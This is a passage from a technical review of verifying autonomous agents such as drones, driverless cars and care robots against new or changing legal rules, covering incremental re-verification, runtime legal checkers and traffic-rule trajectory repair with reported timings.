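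European guidance is also meant to prevent conflicts between two descriptions of the same zone. When a zone spans a border, EASA advises each country to publish the whole zone, including the neighbour's part, and to coordinate so that the data match. Each country is responsible for the quality of the data about its own side, so if the two files differed, an agent could sensibly use each country's data for that country's territory.

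Sometimes two rules apply at once and an agent cannot obey both. In their certification framework, Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers, for fast reactions, explicit rules and broader principles, and consider how to certify each one. Newly published regulations would belong in the rules layer, and the agent would use the principles to choose between conflicting rules.

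A "rulebook" can make such principles precise by ranking rules by importance. Manas and colleagues give the example of ranking collision avoidance above staying in the centre of the lane. An agent can then break the less important rule when it has to. But a developer's ranking has no legal force, and two countries might rank the same rules differently. Authorities would therefore need to publish their priorities along with their rules.

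### False, outdated and missing rules

A proof that a plan complies with regulations is only as reliable as the rules it uses. For example, the earlier formula forbids an aircraft to enter a zone without permission. If the file that should list the zones is empty, the agent treats every location as outside a zone. It can then correctly prove that any plan satisfies the formula, including a plan to fly straight through a zone without permission.

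Outdated files are the easiest problem to detect. In U-space, the European Commission requires service providers to send zone information with the time of its last update, plus a version number, a period of validity or both. An agent can use these to reject old data. Outside U-space, update schedules vary. Luxembourg's Direction de l'Aviation Civile (2022) said its file was refreshed every five minutes, while Switzerland updates its file daily and Italy follows the 28-day cycle of aviation publications.

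Version numbers also help after something has gone wrong. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit from one that speeds because it believes speeding is the best way to avoid an accident. A record of which version of the rules the car had would help investigators tell the two cases apart.

An agent cannot tell from a file's version number whether a zone is missing from the file. A country without a file may still have zones, as the 14 countries in DroneTrake's survey illustrate. The agent should therefore treat missing data as unknown rules rather than permission to fly, and use its fallback.

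Authentication guards against false data by checking who sent the information and that nobody has altered it. U-space providers must use a common secure communication protocol and protect the information they exchange. In Italy's machine service, the server and the user check each other's identity by each presenting a certificate, a digital document in which a trusted issuer vouches for the holder's identity.

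This kind of access control also keeps most users out, a problem noted in the survey. To prove that a file is genuine without restricting who can read it, an authority can add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature remains valid when people copy the file but fails the check if anyone changes the file. It doesn't protect against the authority's own mistakes, such as signing a file with the wrong coordinates.

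Authentication matters even more for emergency messages. If a manufacturer accepted a forged geofencing message, an attacker could clear a district of driverless taxis or keep them away from people who need them. The check has to be automatic because two minutes leaves little time to telephone the sender. It must also cover the date, because an attacker could resend an old message whose signature is still valid.

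## Agents that re-verify themselves after a change

Dennis and Fisher's proposal depends on much faster verification. Agents that learn while they work have the same need, because each change to a plan could break a rule that the plan used to obey. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, which first appeared in 2000, Gordon (2011) looked for ways to recheck such an agent without repeating the whole proof. Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human is too general for a checker, so Gordon works with specific rules, such as one against deleting a user's files.

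### Plans as automata

In Gordon's paper, a plan is a finite-state automaton with one or more starting states and transitions that lead from one state to another when certain actions occur. The plan allows every infinite sequence of actions that begins in a starting state and follows the transitions. It satisfies a rule if the rule holds for all of those sequences.

Gordon concentrates on two kinds of rule. An invariance rule, □¬p, forbids the action p at all times. A response rule, □(p ⇒ ◇q), requires that whenever p happens, q happens eventually.

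A corrected version of the invented Request plan makes a small automaton, with Approaching as its starting state:

| State | Possible step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Asks for permission | Waiting |
| Approaching | Turns away | Detouring |
| Waiting | Gets permission and enters the zone | Crossing |
| Waiting | Gets no permission and stays outside | Detouring |
| Crossing | Lands | Landed |
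| Detouring | Lands | Landed |
| Landed | Stays on the ground | Landed |

This plan satisfies the invariance rule that the aircraft never enters the zone without permission. It also satisfies the response rule that the aircraft eventually lands after asking for permission.

Developers verify the first version of a plan before deployment. In the field, the agent changes its automaton one small step at a time and re-verifies it after each change. If the check fails, the agent can undo the change and try another, or repair the plan some other way. Gordon leaves repair to future research.

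### Changes that need no new check

Suppose the aircraft's radio fails, and the agent deletes the step of asking for permission. The original proof already covered every sequence that the plan still allows, so any rule proved for the original plan still holds. Gordon proves this for plans of any size and for any rule that temporal logic can express.

The result holds only if the plan still gives the agent a next step whatever happens, which Gordon assumes because the definition counts only endless sequences. If the agent deleted the landing step from Detouring, no endless sequence would pass through that state. The rule about landing would then still hold under the definition, even though a real aircraft on a detour would have no instructions.

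Redirecting a step is less safe. Suppose an aircraft that gets no permission used to go on to Detouring, but now goes back to Waiting and circles. It can do nothing new, so it cannot break a prohibition that it used to obey. Gordon proves that this holds for any change that makes no new state or action reachable. But the aircraft might now circle forever, which breaks the rule that it must eventually land. Adding a step carries no guarantee for either kind of rule.

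When rules cover several agents and each agent has its own plan, these results weaken further, and only the guarantee for deletions still holds. Gordon's example has two rovers and a lander on another planet, and one rule forbids a rover to deliver samples to the lander while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Redirecting a step in the lander's plan can lead the group into a combination of states it could not reach before, even though the lander itself does nothing new.

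### Checking only what changed

For the other changes, Gordon's algorithms shorten the search. The agent keeps a record of the states that the previous search reached. When a transition changes, the new search starts from the reachable states where that transition begins. It follows the changed transition and whatever can come after it, but doesn't search what comes before it again.

The agent has even less to check when it adds an action to an existing transition. Suppose it considers also letting the aircraft go from Waiting to Crossing by entering without a reply, which was the mistake in the original Request plan. The aircraft could already reach Crossing, so no new state becomes reachable and the agent only has to examine the new action. That action would take the aircraft into the zone without permission, so the agent rejects the change.

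Gordon has a similar but more conservative shortcut for response rules. It rejects an action that would create a new obligation or might let the agent skip a required response. It never approves a change that breaks the rule, but it rejects some harmless changes.

To measure the time saved, Gordon used groups of three agents whose plans had 25 or 45 states each. Combining three 45-state plans gives 45³, or 91,125, joint states, with 12 possible joint actions in each. She randomly generated plans that were guaranteed to obey the rules at first, made one random change, and timed the algorithms on the same plans. The averages below are for the 45-state plans and cover 30 runs, six for each of five rules.

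| Change | Kind of rule | Full check | Incremental check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any transition | Invariance | 0.40 s | Under 0.002 s |
| Any transition | Response | 0.77 s | 0.09 s |
| New action on an existing transition | Invariance | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s |
| New action on an existing transition | Response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s |

The last row shows a speed-up of about half a billion times, but this overstates the practical gain. The full check continued after the first violation and found more than 12,000 violations per run on average, each of which required extra searching. In the experiment where the changes happened to break no rules, a full check of a response rule took less than a second.

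The cautious shortcut also raised many false alarms, which made up a third of its verdicts for the 25-state plans and half for the 45-state plans. Gordon replies that an agent could try a long series of alternative changes in less time than one full check takes. That is a good answer for a learning agent with many small changes to choose from, but an aircraft near a border may have only two or three plans, and wrongly rejecting the one lawful plan could force it to turn back.

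The more general incremental algorithms also have the same worst case as a full check, because a single change can affect every state that follows. Gordon's method does not handle rules with time limits, such as California's two-minute rule.

### When the rule changes and the plan stays the same

In the notation S, D ⊨ R, Gordon changes the agent's behaviour S and keeps the requirements R fixed, whereas a new jurisdiction changes R and leaves S as it was. The guarantee for deletions relies on an existing proof that the plan obeys the rule. No such proof exists yet for a new rule, though some of the savings in re-verification still carry over.

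The agent needs no new search if the old rule implies the new one. An aircraft that provably stays 500 feet from other aircraft also obeys a rule that requires 400 feet. If a country's code repeats most of the rules that the agent already obeys, the agent only has to check the rules that differ. Both shortcuts work only if the assumptions D also hold in the new country.

Gordon's record of reachable states is also useful, because what a plan can reach depends on the plan and its surroundings, not on the rule. Developers could store the list of reachable actions before deployment, and the agent could check a new prohibition against it. In Gordon's experiments, that list would have at most 12 entries. Response rules take more work because they depend on the order of events, so the agent would have to search the stored automaton again. Neither method works if the rule refers to something the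 automaton leaves out. For example, if the automaton did not record whether the aircraft was in a restricted zone, the agent would first have to build a larger one.

Once a plan fails the check and the agent starts to change it, the new rule stays fixed, so Gordon's results apply again. In particular, deleting an unlawful option cannot make the plan violate the older rules.

Plans with priorities are an exception, as in the forbidden-zone example, where the agent had to recheck the older rules after ruling out two plans. Gordon's automata leave open which of the allowed actions the agent picks, so her proofs already cover every choice. Developers could get the same benefit by ignoring priorities during verification, but then more plans would fail verification. The robot with one plan for obstacles and one for paths would fail even with its priorities in the right order, because the proof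 would have to cover the case where it follows a path towards an obstacle.

### Assumptions that shorten the search

Assuming that certain events never happen can also save time, as in the cruise control study that Dennis describes. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, give the details. They checked this requirement:

□(B safe ⇒ □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

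Here ∨ means "or". Once the car has believed that it is safe to accelerate, it must always eventually believe that it is safe or that it is braking. With the two assumptions about drivers, the check took 8 minutes 22 seconds instead of 32 minutes 17 seconds.

The team wrote the assumptions in a notation for allowed sequences of events. Their software generated both the checker's model and the running car's monitor from that description, so the monitor checks the same assumptions that the proof relies on. To test the software, they also used it to generate a model without assumptions. The checker took 30 minutes and 37 seconds on this model and found the same number of states as in the one they had built by hand.

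The monitor gets a notice whenever the car gains or loses a belief about its surroundings or performs an action. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that developers use the monitor's warnings during testing to correct their assumptions and verify again. After deployment, a warning could prompt the car to hand over to a person or a fail-safe system, or to check whether it is still safe. They add that a broken assumption doesn't always mean danger.

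Assumptions about other people's behaviour are especially likely to fail in a new country. A monitor would alert the agent when its proof no longer applied, but the agent would need a fallback for the eight minutes or more that a new proof might take.

Checking time also depends on how the agent is modelled. Gordon's full search of up to 91,125 joint states took about 0.2 seconds on a workstation from around 2000, while the cruise control check took half an hour for fewer than 5,000 states. This is probably because Gordon's program looks up transitions in a table, whereas the later checker runs the agent's actual code. A simpler model might therefore help an agent more than a faster computer would, but someone would have to show that the model matched the code.

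### Self-adaptive software

Self-adaptive systems are programs that monitor themselves and their surroundings and change their configuration when necessary. Researchers have developed several ways to verify a new configuration quickly.

One approach, described in *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (2022), is for developers to derive formulas from the model before deployment, so that the running system only has to fill in measured values. Suppose a drone sends each position report up to three times, and each attempt fails independently with probability p. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − p³, which is 99.9% if p is 0.1 and 97.3% if p is 0.3. If the drone enters a country that requires 99% reliability instead of 95%, it can compare the same result with the new threshold. The method therefore also works for new rules, as long as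 only a number changes.

Caching and lookahead also save time. Caching keeps recent results for reuse, and lookahead verifies configurations that the system will probably need soon. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) reports that verifying one configuration took under 10 milliseconds for an underwater vehicle and under 30 for a trading system. In related work on the underwater vehicle, caching and lookahead cut the average time to select a new configuration more than tenfold in many scenarios. Lookahead would suit an aircraft with a known route, which could check its plans against the next country's rules long before reaching the border, but it would not help with a rule that appears at the last minute.

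Some systems save time by accepting an estimate instead of a proof. *ActivFORMS*, a method for building self-adaptive systems, runs repeated simulations to predict quantities such as energy use. In a test on a network of 15 sensor nodes, tightening the permitted error from 2% to 0.5% raised the average verification time from 2.51 to 17.83 milliseconds (*ActivFORMS*, 2019). Such an estimate is good enough for choosing an efficient configuration, but it cannot prove that an aircraft will never enter a forbidden zone.

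Other tools reuse work across similar models. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes some that can verify many configurations of a system together. The software library in *Verse* (2023) reuses earlier calculations when a user changes the conditions under which vehicles switch between modes but not how they move.

These methods mostly deal with changes in the system or its surroundings. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) studies changes in the requirement itself. It uses a network of medical sensors that must send a patient's readings soon after a central unit requests them. A person can change the deadline from two seconds to three or add a sensor, and the software adjusts the monitor while it runs. On a 16 MHz microcontroller, adjusting the monitor took 1.01 milliseconds, compared with 5.11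 milliseconds for replacing it.

More importantly, the adjusted monitor keeps its record of which sensors have already replied. A new monitor would start from the beginning and miss the request in progress. An aircraft that crossed a border while waiting for permission would also need its monitor to keep such a record. But the method monitors only the current execution, and a person has to decide how each requirement should change.

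*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to an agent that checks its stored plans. In one of its tests, a simulated robot has to visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle, and its moves sometimes slip sideways. The robot's plans are short lists of rules written by a language model. Before each run, the robot receives a new map, and a program verifies the current plan on it. If the plan fails, the program looks for a stored plan that passes, and if there is none, it has the language model write a new one. It uses the new plan only if that plan passes too, so the system's safety does not depend on the language model being right.

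Verifying a stored plan took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one took 808 seconds (over 13 minutes). The robot rarely needed a new plan, because stored plans were enough for about 85% of runs in hand-picked sequences and about 95% in random ones. On a harder task, a version of the game Pac-Man, all 13 attempts to generate a plan failed.

These are the most encouraging timings for Dennis and Fisher's proposal, but the task is easier than theirs in several ways. The maps change while the requirements stay the same. The robot needs only a 70% chance of avoiding the obstacle on the way to each goal, which would be far too low for aviation. When no plan passes, the program postpones the run, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

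### Fitting the check into the time available

Whether a check is fast enough depends on how soon the agent must obey the new rule. The requirement can take the form of an inequality:

t_rule + t_check + t_replan + t_fallback ≤ T

T is the time budget, from when the agent learns of the rule until it has to act under it. In that time, the agent must obtain the rule in usable form, check its plans, change them if necessary, and still be able to reach a fallback if no plan passes.

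A hypothetical aircraft flying at 50 metres per second learns of a new rule when it is 20 kilometres, or 400 seconds, from the boundary where the rule applies. Its fallback is to turn back. If it turns at 0.83 degrees per second, the rate in Webster and colleagues' simulator, it travels another 3.5 kilometres towards the boundary before it is flying parallel to it. It must therefore begin the turn 69 seconds before it would reach the boundary. If downloading and authenticating the rule takes 10 seconds, 321 seconds remain for checking and replanning.

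The next table shows how far from the boundary the same aircraft would have to be for various tasks. The timings come from different programs and computers, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Task | Time | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Verify one stored plan (Arya and colleagues) | 2.7 s | 4 km |
| Check the cruise control with assumptions | 8 min 22 s | 29 km |
| Generate a new plan (Arya and colleagues) | 13 min 28 s | 44 km |
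| Check the cruise control without assumptions | 32 min 17 s | 101 km |
| Check the Executive's fuel requirement | Almost 2 hours | About 360 km |

At 20 kilometres, the aircraft could verify more than 100 stored plans at Arya and colleagues' speed, but it could not finish any of the other tasks. It would have to abandon an unfinished check after 331 seconds and turn back. If it learned of the rule an hour sooner, it would have time for any one of these tasks except the fuel check. If it learned of the rule only 3 kilometres from the boundary, it could not turn back in time at that rate of turn, however fast its checker was.

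## Planning agents with a built-in legal checker

An agent that has only a few minutes to act on a new rule may not have time to check everything it could do. It can save time by checking only the plan it is about to carry out. This is easier if developers keep the rules separate from the planning program, so that they can change one without rewriting the other. Researchers have built several such systems, which differ in how much they check and in what happens when the rules forbid everything the agent proposes.

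### A planner that submits its plans for approval

Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues describe one such agent in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (2025). It moves personal data between a company's servers, some inside the European Union and some outside. For each task, it has to load a user's data, process them to produce recommendations, and deliver the result to a particular server. A simplified version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what the agent may do. The main legal question is whether the owner of each piece of data permits it to leave the EU.

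The planner breaks the task into smaller tasks until it has only actions the software can carry out directly. It first builds the plan with the lowest total penalty, counting 1 for most steps and 10 for steps involving a busy server. A separate legal checker then examines each action and rejects the plan if any action is illegal. The planner then submits the plan with the next lowest penalty and continues until it has enough legal plans or runs out of plans. Finally, an ethical checker picks one of the legal plans by comparing them on six criteria in a fixed order, starting with the security of the servers and the amount of sensitive data used. A later criterion matters only if plans tie on all the earlier ones.

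Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance*, describe an earlier version of the legal check in more detail. The checker first determines whether the data are personal and whether the GDPR applies. If not, it treats the action as legal, because it contains no other law. If the GDPR does apply, the owner must have consented to the purpose, and the destination of any transfer must also meet the GDPR's conditions. In their example, the owner has consented to the use of one data set for recommendations and another for analysis. A plan that used the second set for recommendations would fail even if the data never left the EU.

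The checker judges one proposed list of actions, which takes much less work than searching every run that could follow. However, because it examines actions one at a time, it cannot detect a missing one. If the law required servers to delete their copies of the data afterwards, a plan without the deletion would pass, because every action in it is legal. The list also covers only the case where every step succeeds. If a server fails halfway through, the agent makes a new plan and has it checked, but no earlier check has shown that the agent can still finish legally.

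### The cost of checking again

The 2025 study tested the system in eight scenarios, most of which involve a change after the agent has started work. In one, the agent has just loaded five items of a user's data for delivery outside the EU when the user withdraws permission to send one of them. The legal checker rejects the old plan, and the planner switches to a different set of three items. In a longer version, the user then withdraws permission for one of those three, and the planner has to find another set.

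The team compared three ways for the planner and the checkers to share information. In default mode, the planner holds all the facts, and the checkers query it as needed and recheck the plans after every action. In all-subscription mode, each checker keeps its own copy of every fact, so it doesn't have to query the planner. It still rechecks the plans after almost every action, because almost every action changes some fact. In subscription mode, each checker lists only the facts that matter to its rules, and the planner skips the check after a successful action that changes none of them.

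All three modes led to a legal plan, but they took very different amounts of work. The table gives the total computing time and the number of exchanges between the planner and the checkers for four of the scenarios.

| What changes during the run | Default | All-subscription | Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.38 s, 16,916 exchanges | 1.37 s, 84 exchanges | 0.46 s, 25 exchanges |
| User withdraws one permission | 3.40 s, 41,069 exchanges | 3.66 s, 157 exchanges | 0.83 s, 47 exchanges |
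| User withdraws two permissions in turn | 86.0 s, 92,655 exchanges | 86.0 s, 337 exchanges | 49.7 s, 73 exchanges |
| User withdraws a permission, then a server becomes less secure | 19.4 s, 60,612 exchanges | 19.3 s, 216 exchanges | 11.0 s, 107 exchanges |

Subscription mode was the most efficient throughout. On average it needed 48% of the default mode's computing time and 0.13% of its exchanges. The exchanges took almost no time in the experiment because everything ran on one laptop, but they would take longer if the legal checker ran on a server in another country. At 10 milliseconds each, the exchanges in the third scenario would add more than 15 minutes in default mode and less than a second in subscription mode.

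Even in subscription mode, the second withdrawal raised the total time to almost 50 seconds, probably because the planner had to build and discard many plans that ranked well but used forbidden data. An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second would cover about 2.5 kilometres in that time.

Subscription mode also depends on a complete list of relevant facts. If a new law made the age of a data set relevant and nobody added age to the list, a successful action could change the age without triggering a check. Whoever updates the legal checker must therefore update the list as well. All-subscription mode avoids this risk but takes about twice as long.

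The law does not change in any of the eight scenarios. A withdrawn permission is a new fact under an existing rule, like the airspace closures that Webster and colleagues' Executive could handle. Because the legal checker is a separate program, a company could in principle replace it or add one for another country. Hayashi and colleagues leave combining checkers from different countries to future work.

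### When the checker rejects every plan

A user of this system could easily make a task impossible. The agent can choose between three recommendation programs, but all three need the same category of data. If the user forbade that data to leave the EU, no legal plan could deliver recommendations to a server outside it. Hayashi and colleagues do not describe what the agent would do once the planner ran out of plans. In the experiments, the planner considered at most 16 plans. If that limit includes rejected plans, the agent could give up even though a higher-cost legal plan exists.

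*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares two other planning agents that have an explicit response to breaking a built-in directive. The first stops and waits for a new command, while the second looks for another way to reach its goal. The second agent checks whether its next action would break a directive, for example by taking a drone into a hazardous area. If so, it chooses the permitted move that brings it closest to its destination. It looks only one step ahead, so it may take a detour that a longer search would have avoided.

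Another option is to refuse to act. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built a chat agent whose users can change the rules during a conversation. A user might say, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates." When Socrates asks what that user likes, the agent answers only if it can prove from the user's stated rules that sharing is permitted. Otherwise it replies, "Sorry I can't say." The agent treats anything the user has not permitted as forbidden. This is a sensible default for private information, but it would keep a drone from flying wherever the law lists only prohibitions.

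The agent also resolves conflicts between rules in a fixed way. A narrow permission creates an exception to an earlier, broader prohibition, but a later prohibition that is at least as broad cancels the permission. If a permission and a prohibition only partly overlap, the prohibition applies where they overlap, whichever came first. Olson and colleagues proved that the agent can never conclude that the same act is both permitted and forbidden. The agent gave the right answer in all 1,536 test dialogues. These results are good evidence that an agent can take in new rules while it runs, but the test covered only one kind of action, and the agent cannot weigh one person's rules against another's.

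### A robot whose rules override its plans

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SLEEC@run.time, where SLEEC stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". The system monitors for situations in which a rule applies and then overrides the robot's plan, instead of checking the plan beforehand.

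Each rule has a default followed by a series of exceptions. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (2026), by the same team, gives a rule for a firefighting drone. When the drone starts its camera, it must sound an alarm. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead, but if the temperature is also above 35°C, the rule requires nothing. An exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply, so a drone in hot air with nobody nearby must still sound the alarm.

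The team's main example is a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. One of its nine rules covers the start of a training session. In the first version, the last exception dealt with a patient's physical discomfort. After interviews with academic experts, the team changed it to deal with a conflict between privacy and heat, and added two rules for the patient's reply. The new rules are meant to work like this when a patient is ready to start:

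| Situation | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| The patient has no concern about privacy | Greet the patient and start |
| The patient wants privacy and the room is cool | Greet the patient, close the door and start |
| The patient wants privacy and the room is at 26°C or above | Ask permission to keep the door open |
| The patient agrees | Greet the patient and start |
| The patient refuses | Close the door and alert a nurse |

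To apply such a change, the team translates the new rules into a formal model and uploads it to the enforcement software, which can keep running. The robot's own planning program does not need to change. In this case, the revision happened before the tests, and the published experiments do not include a rule change during a session.

Before uploading a model, the team checks its rules for errors. Random simulation tests whether the rules produce contradictory orders, such as opening and closing the door at the same time. Another tool looks for rules that can never apply or that set the same value in different ways. Neither check proves that the robot's plans obey the rules, and random simulation covers only the situations it generates.

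During operation, a monitor turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the room is too warm". The rule model then determines what the robot must do, and the robot does this before any tasks it had already planned. In 750 tests with simulated conditions, the system always chose the action the rules prescribed. The response reached the robot in 76 milliseconds on average, of which the rule model took less than 2.

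A robot can follow a badly written rule correctly and still do the wrong thing, and the published version of the door rule seems to have this problem. Its last exception requires the robot to do nothing if "permission was not asked". When a patient who wants privacy is ready in a warm room, the robot has not asked yet, so it would do nothing and never ask. GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package*, which accompanies the study, has the same wording. The team probably meant "permission was already asked", and the mistake may be only in the text. But tests that compare the robot's actions with its rules would not reveal such a mistake.

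SLEEC@run.time checks only the present situation, without searching all possible runs or evaluating a proposed plan, so, like a runtime monitor, it may act too late. To keep an aircraft out of a forbidden zone, a rule would need an early trigger, such as the aircraft coming within a certain distance of the boundary.

The system never rejects a plan, so it cannot run out of them. If no rule applies, the robot carries on with what it was doing. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete set of rules could therefore let it reach an unacceptable state it cannot correct. Some rules include a fallback. For example, if the robot fails to wake a sleeping patient for a meal within five minutes, it must alert a nurse. But the prototype on the real humanoid robot does not yet handle time limits.

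The system is fast enough for rule sets much larger than this one. With about 300 clauses, counting defaults and exceptions, the rule model took less than 300 milliseconds. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so 3,000 clauses might take about half a minute. Checking a whole traffic code could therefore take too long in a moving vehicle unless developers split it into smaller sets for different situations.

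### Rules that switch with the context

Dennis and Fisher worked on a system that searches all possible runs before deployment. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues describe it in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021). The agent has a default set of values and a list of contexts. Each context pairs a condition, such as "it is night", with the changes to make to the defaults while that condition holds.

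In a simple example, an agent decides whether to turn off the lights in a home. Having the lights off is worth 1 point because it saves electricity. In the evening, a 10-point penalty for poor visibility brings the score for turning them off to −9, so the agent leaves them on. At night the agent decides the same way, but the penalty is 0, so turning the lights off scores 1 and the agent does so.

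In each cycle of the full system, the agent updates its beliefs, returns to the default values, and applies the changes for every context that currently holds. An ethical reasoner then works out which actions are permissible, and the agent carries out one of them. The team tried two reasoners. The first permits only the actions with the highest total score. The second follows Kant's principle that nobody should be merely a means to someone else's end. With this reasoner, the agent may turn on a games console to quieten noisy children while a parent wraps their presents, because the children benefit from the presents. It may not do so just to let the parent watch television.

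If the reasoner permits no action, the agent does nothing. This can happen only with the Kantian reasoner, because a reasoner that scores actions always permits the one with the highest score. Doing nothing is usually harmless in a home, but not during a fire.

The team therefore used a model checker to verify the agent's response to fire. The requirement is:

□(B fire ⇒ ◇A evacuate)

The checker tried every combination of contexts and every sequence in which they could change. It proved that both versions of the agent always eventually try to evacuate the house if they believe there is a fire, whether it is day or night and whatever the children are doing. As with the head-on rule for aircraft, the proof does not show how soon the agent will act.

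The same method could handle a change of jurisdiction that developers foresee. A car's default values might allow it to speed briefly to escape a crash. Its developers could add a context with the condition "the car is in Germany" that makes speeding unacceptable, and then verify, with ¬ for "not":

□(B in_Germany ⇒ ¬A speed)

Because the checker tries every sequence of contexts, the proof would also cover a car that crosses the border during an emergency. Developers would have to ensure that contexts that can apply at the same time do not assign different values to the same thing. If an "emergency" context made speeding acceptable and the German context made it unacceptable, they would have to resolve the conflict before deployment. The system has no general method for resolving such conflicts.

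If the car enters a country that is not on its list, no country's condition holds, so the default values stay in effect. The car would keep behaving as it did at home, with no sign that its proof doesn't cover the local law.

If the car received a new context on arrival, someone would have to run the checker again, because the old proof covers only the contexts that existed when the checker ran. Dennis and colleagues suggest rerunning the checker when users edit their own values, since a counterexample could show users what they had broken, but do not report how long checking takes. A context also cannot add new actions or kinds of facts to the model. If the model cannot represent permission to enter a zone, no context can make the agent wait for that permission.

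Developers could prepare for this by adding a context that applies when the agent is in none of the places on its list. They could then prove in advance that the agent always switches to a fallback in that context. The proof would not require knowing the foreign law, but the developers would still have to choose a fallback.

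## Driverless cars that check and repair each planned path

Other traffic can make a driverless car's plan unlawful or dangerous in under a second, so the car may need a fallback at any moment, even in a country its developers know well. Researchers have built software that checks the next few seconds of planned driving before the car carries them out, either against formal traffic rules or for possible collisions. Of all the work on autonomous agents, this comes closest to formal plan-checking within a fixed time limit, but it handles only traffic rules that experts encoded before the drive.

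### One planning cycle

A driverless car plans a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. The trajectory covers only a few seconds, and the car replaces it long before reaching the end. One research car planned a new 5-second trajectory every 0.2 seconds.

In each cycle, the planner proposes a trajectory and a checker tests it. If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. If it fails, the software repairs it or tries another, and if neither works in time, the car uses a fallback prepared in advance. Because the checker sits between the planner and the controls, developers can change the planner without proving anything about it. *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), a tutorial for lawyers and engineers, covers the methods for each step, from expressing the rules in logic to planning the fallback.

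*From Specifications to Behavior* (Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll, 2019) describes an early version that reduces each possible manoeuvre to a series of positions relative to other road users. Overtaking, for example, becomes "behind, to the left, in front". A standard model checker then tests the series against rules on overtaking and passing from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty.

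The formulas describe endless sequences of events, but a planned manoeuvre ends after a few seconds. Esterle and colleagues therefore extended each plan by repeating its last position forever, which they acknowledge may cause inaccuracies. For example, if a rule required a car to return to its lane eventually after overtaking, a lawful plan that ended halfway through the manoeuvre would fail the check because the car would appear never to return.

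### Replacing only the faulty part

When a trajectory breaks a rule, the car could plan a new one from scratch, but this takes time and can make its driving erratic. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that instead keeps as much of the original trajectory as possible.

Their system uses formal versions of German motorway and intersection rules. The rules are in signal temporal logic, which applies operators such as "always" and "eventually" to quantities that change over time, such as speed and position. One rule requires a car to stand in front of a stop line for three seconds before crossing it. In simplified form:

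□((crosses_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light) ⇒ has_waited_3s)

Before the drive, software splits each formula into smaller conditions and records which combinations would satisfy the rule. During the drive, a monitor checks each new trajectory, and the repair starts if the trajectory violates a rule.

First, a solver chooses which conditions to make true, starting with those that seem easiest to change. The software then works out the latest moment when the car could still make them true by braking, accelerating, steering or holding its speed. It leaves the trajectory before that moment unchanged.

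Reachability analysis calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach from that moment on while meeting the chosen conditions and avoiding collisions. If there are none, the solver rules out that set of conditions and tries another. Otherwise, an optimiser looks for a smooth trajectory within the reachable region. The calculation makes this region slightly too large to avoid leaving out any valid trajectory, so the optimiser's trajectory could still break the rule. The monitor therefore checks the repaired trajectory, and the car uses it only if it passes.

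### A repair at a stop line

In one of the team's examples, a four-second trajectory crosses a stop line at the three-second mark without stopping. Any one of five conditions would satisfy the rule. The solver scores each one using simulations of what the car might do next. A negative score means the condition is currently false, and a score near zero means it looks easy to change.

| Condition that would satisfy the rule | Score |
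|---|---|
| The car had already passed the line a moment earlier | −0.001 |
| The line stays in front of the car | −0.968 |
| The car has already waited at the line for three seconds | −0.970 |
| There is no stop sign | −1.000 |
| A traffic light controls the junction | −1.000 |

The solver tries the first condition, but it concerns the past, so no manoeuvre can satisfy it. The second condition requires the car to stay behind the line, which it can do by braking. The latest moment to brake is 2.4 seconds into the trajectory. The software keeps the first 2.4 seconds and replaces the remaining 1.6 with a stop in front of the line. The whole repair took 88 milliseconds.

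The repaired trajectory obeys the rule because the car does not cross the line within the four seconds. The trajectory is too short to include the full three-second wait, so later cycles have to enforce the rest. In a driving simulator, the planner kept generating plans to drive on, and repeated repairs held the car at the line for the required three seconds. The team also tested the method on a real Volkswagen van, which stopped at a marked line for about five seconds, longer than necessary because processing the sensor data slowed the rest of the software. Such a delay is harmless at a stop line but could matter in moving traffic.

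### How often repair succeeds

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 150 short scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways and intersections, in each of which a vehicle had broken a rule. They compared repair with two ways of planning a new trajectory from scratch, one that solves an optimisation problem and one that generates many candidates and tests them. The table gives success rates across the scenarios and the computing time for one example of each kind.

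| Rules broken | Repair | New plan by optimisation | New plan from candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit | 98.5%, 127 ms | 97.7%, 1,708 ms | 98.4%, 1,408 ms |
| Stop line | 98.9%, 88 ms | 69.7%, 699 ms | 67.0%, 218 ms |
| Giving way at a junction | 75.0%, 193 ms | 33.3%, 2,401 ms | 32.4%, 1,812 ms |

Repair was faster in all three examples. It also succeeded more often at junctions, partly because of how the team set up the comparison. The optimiser can handle only simple shapes, so the team had to enlarge the area where two vehicles' paths cross, which often left no room for a lawful trajectory.

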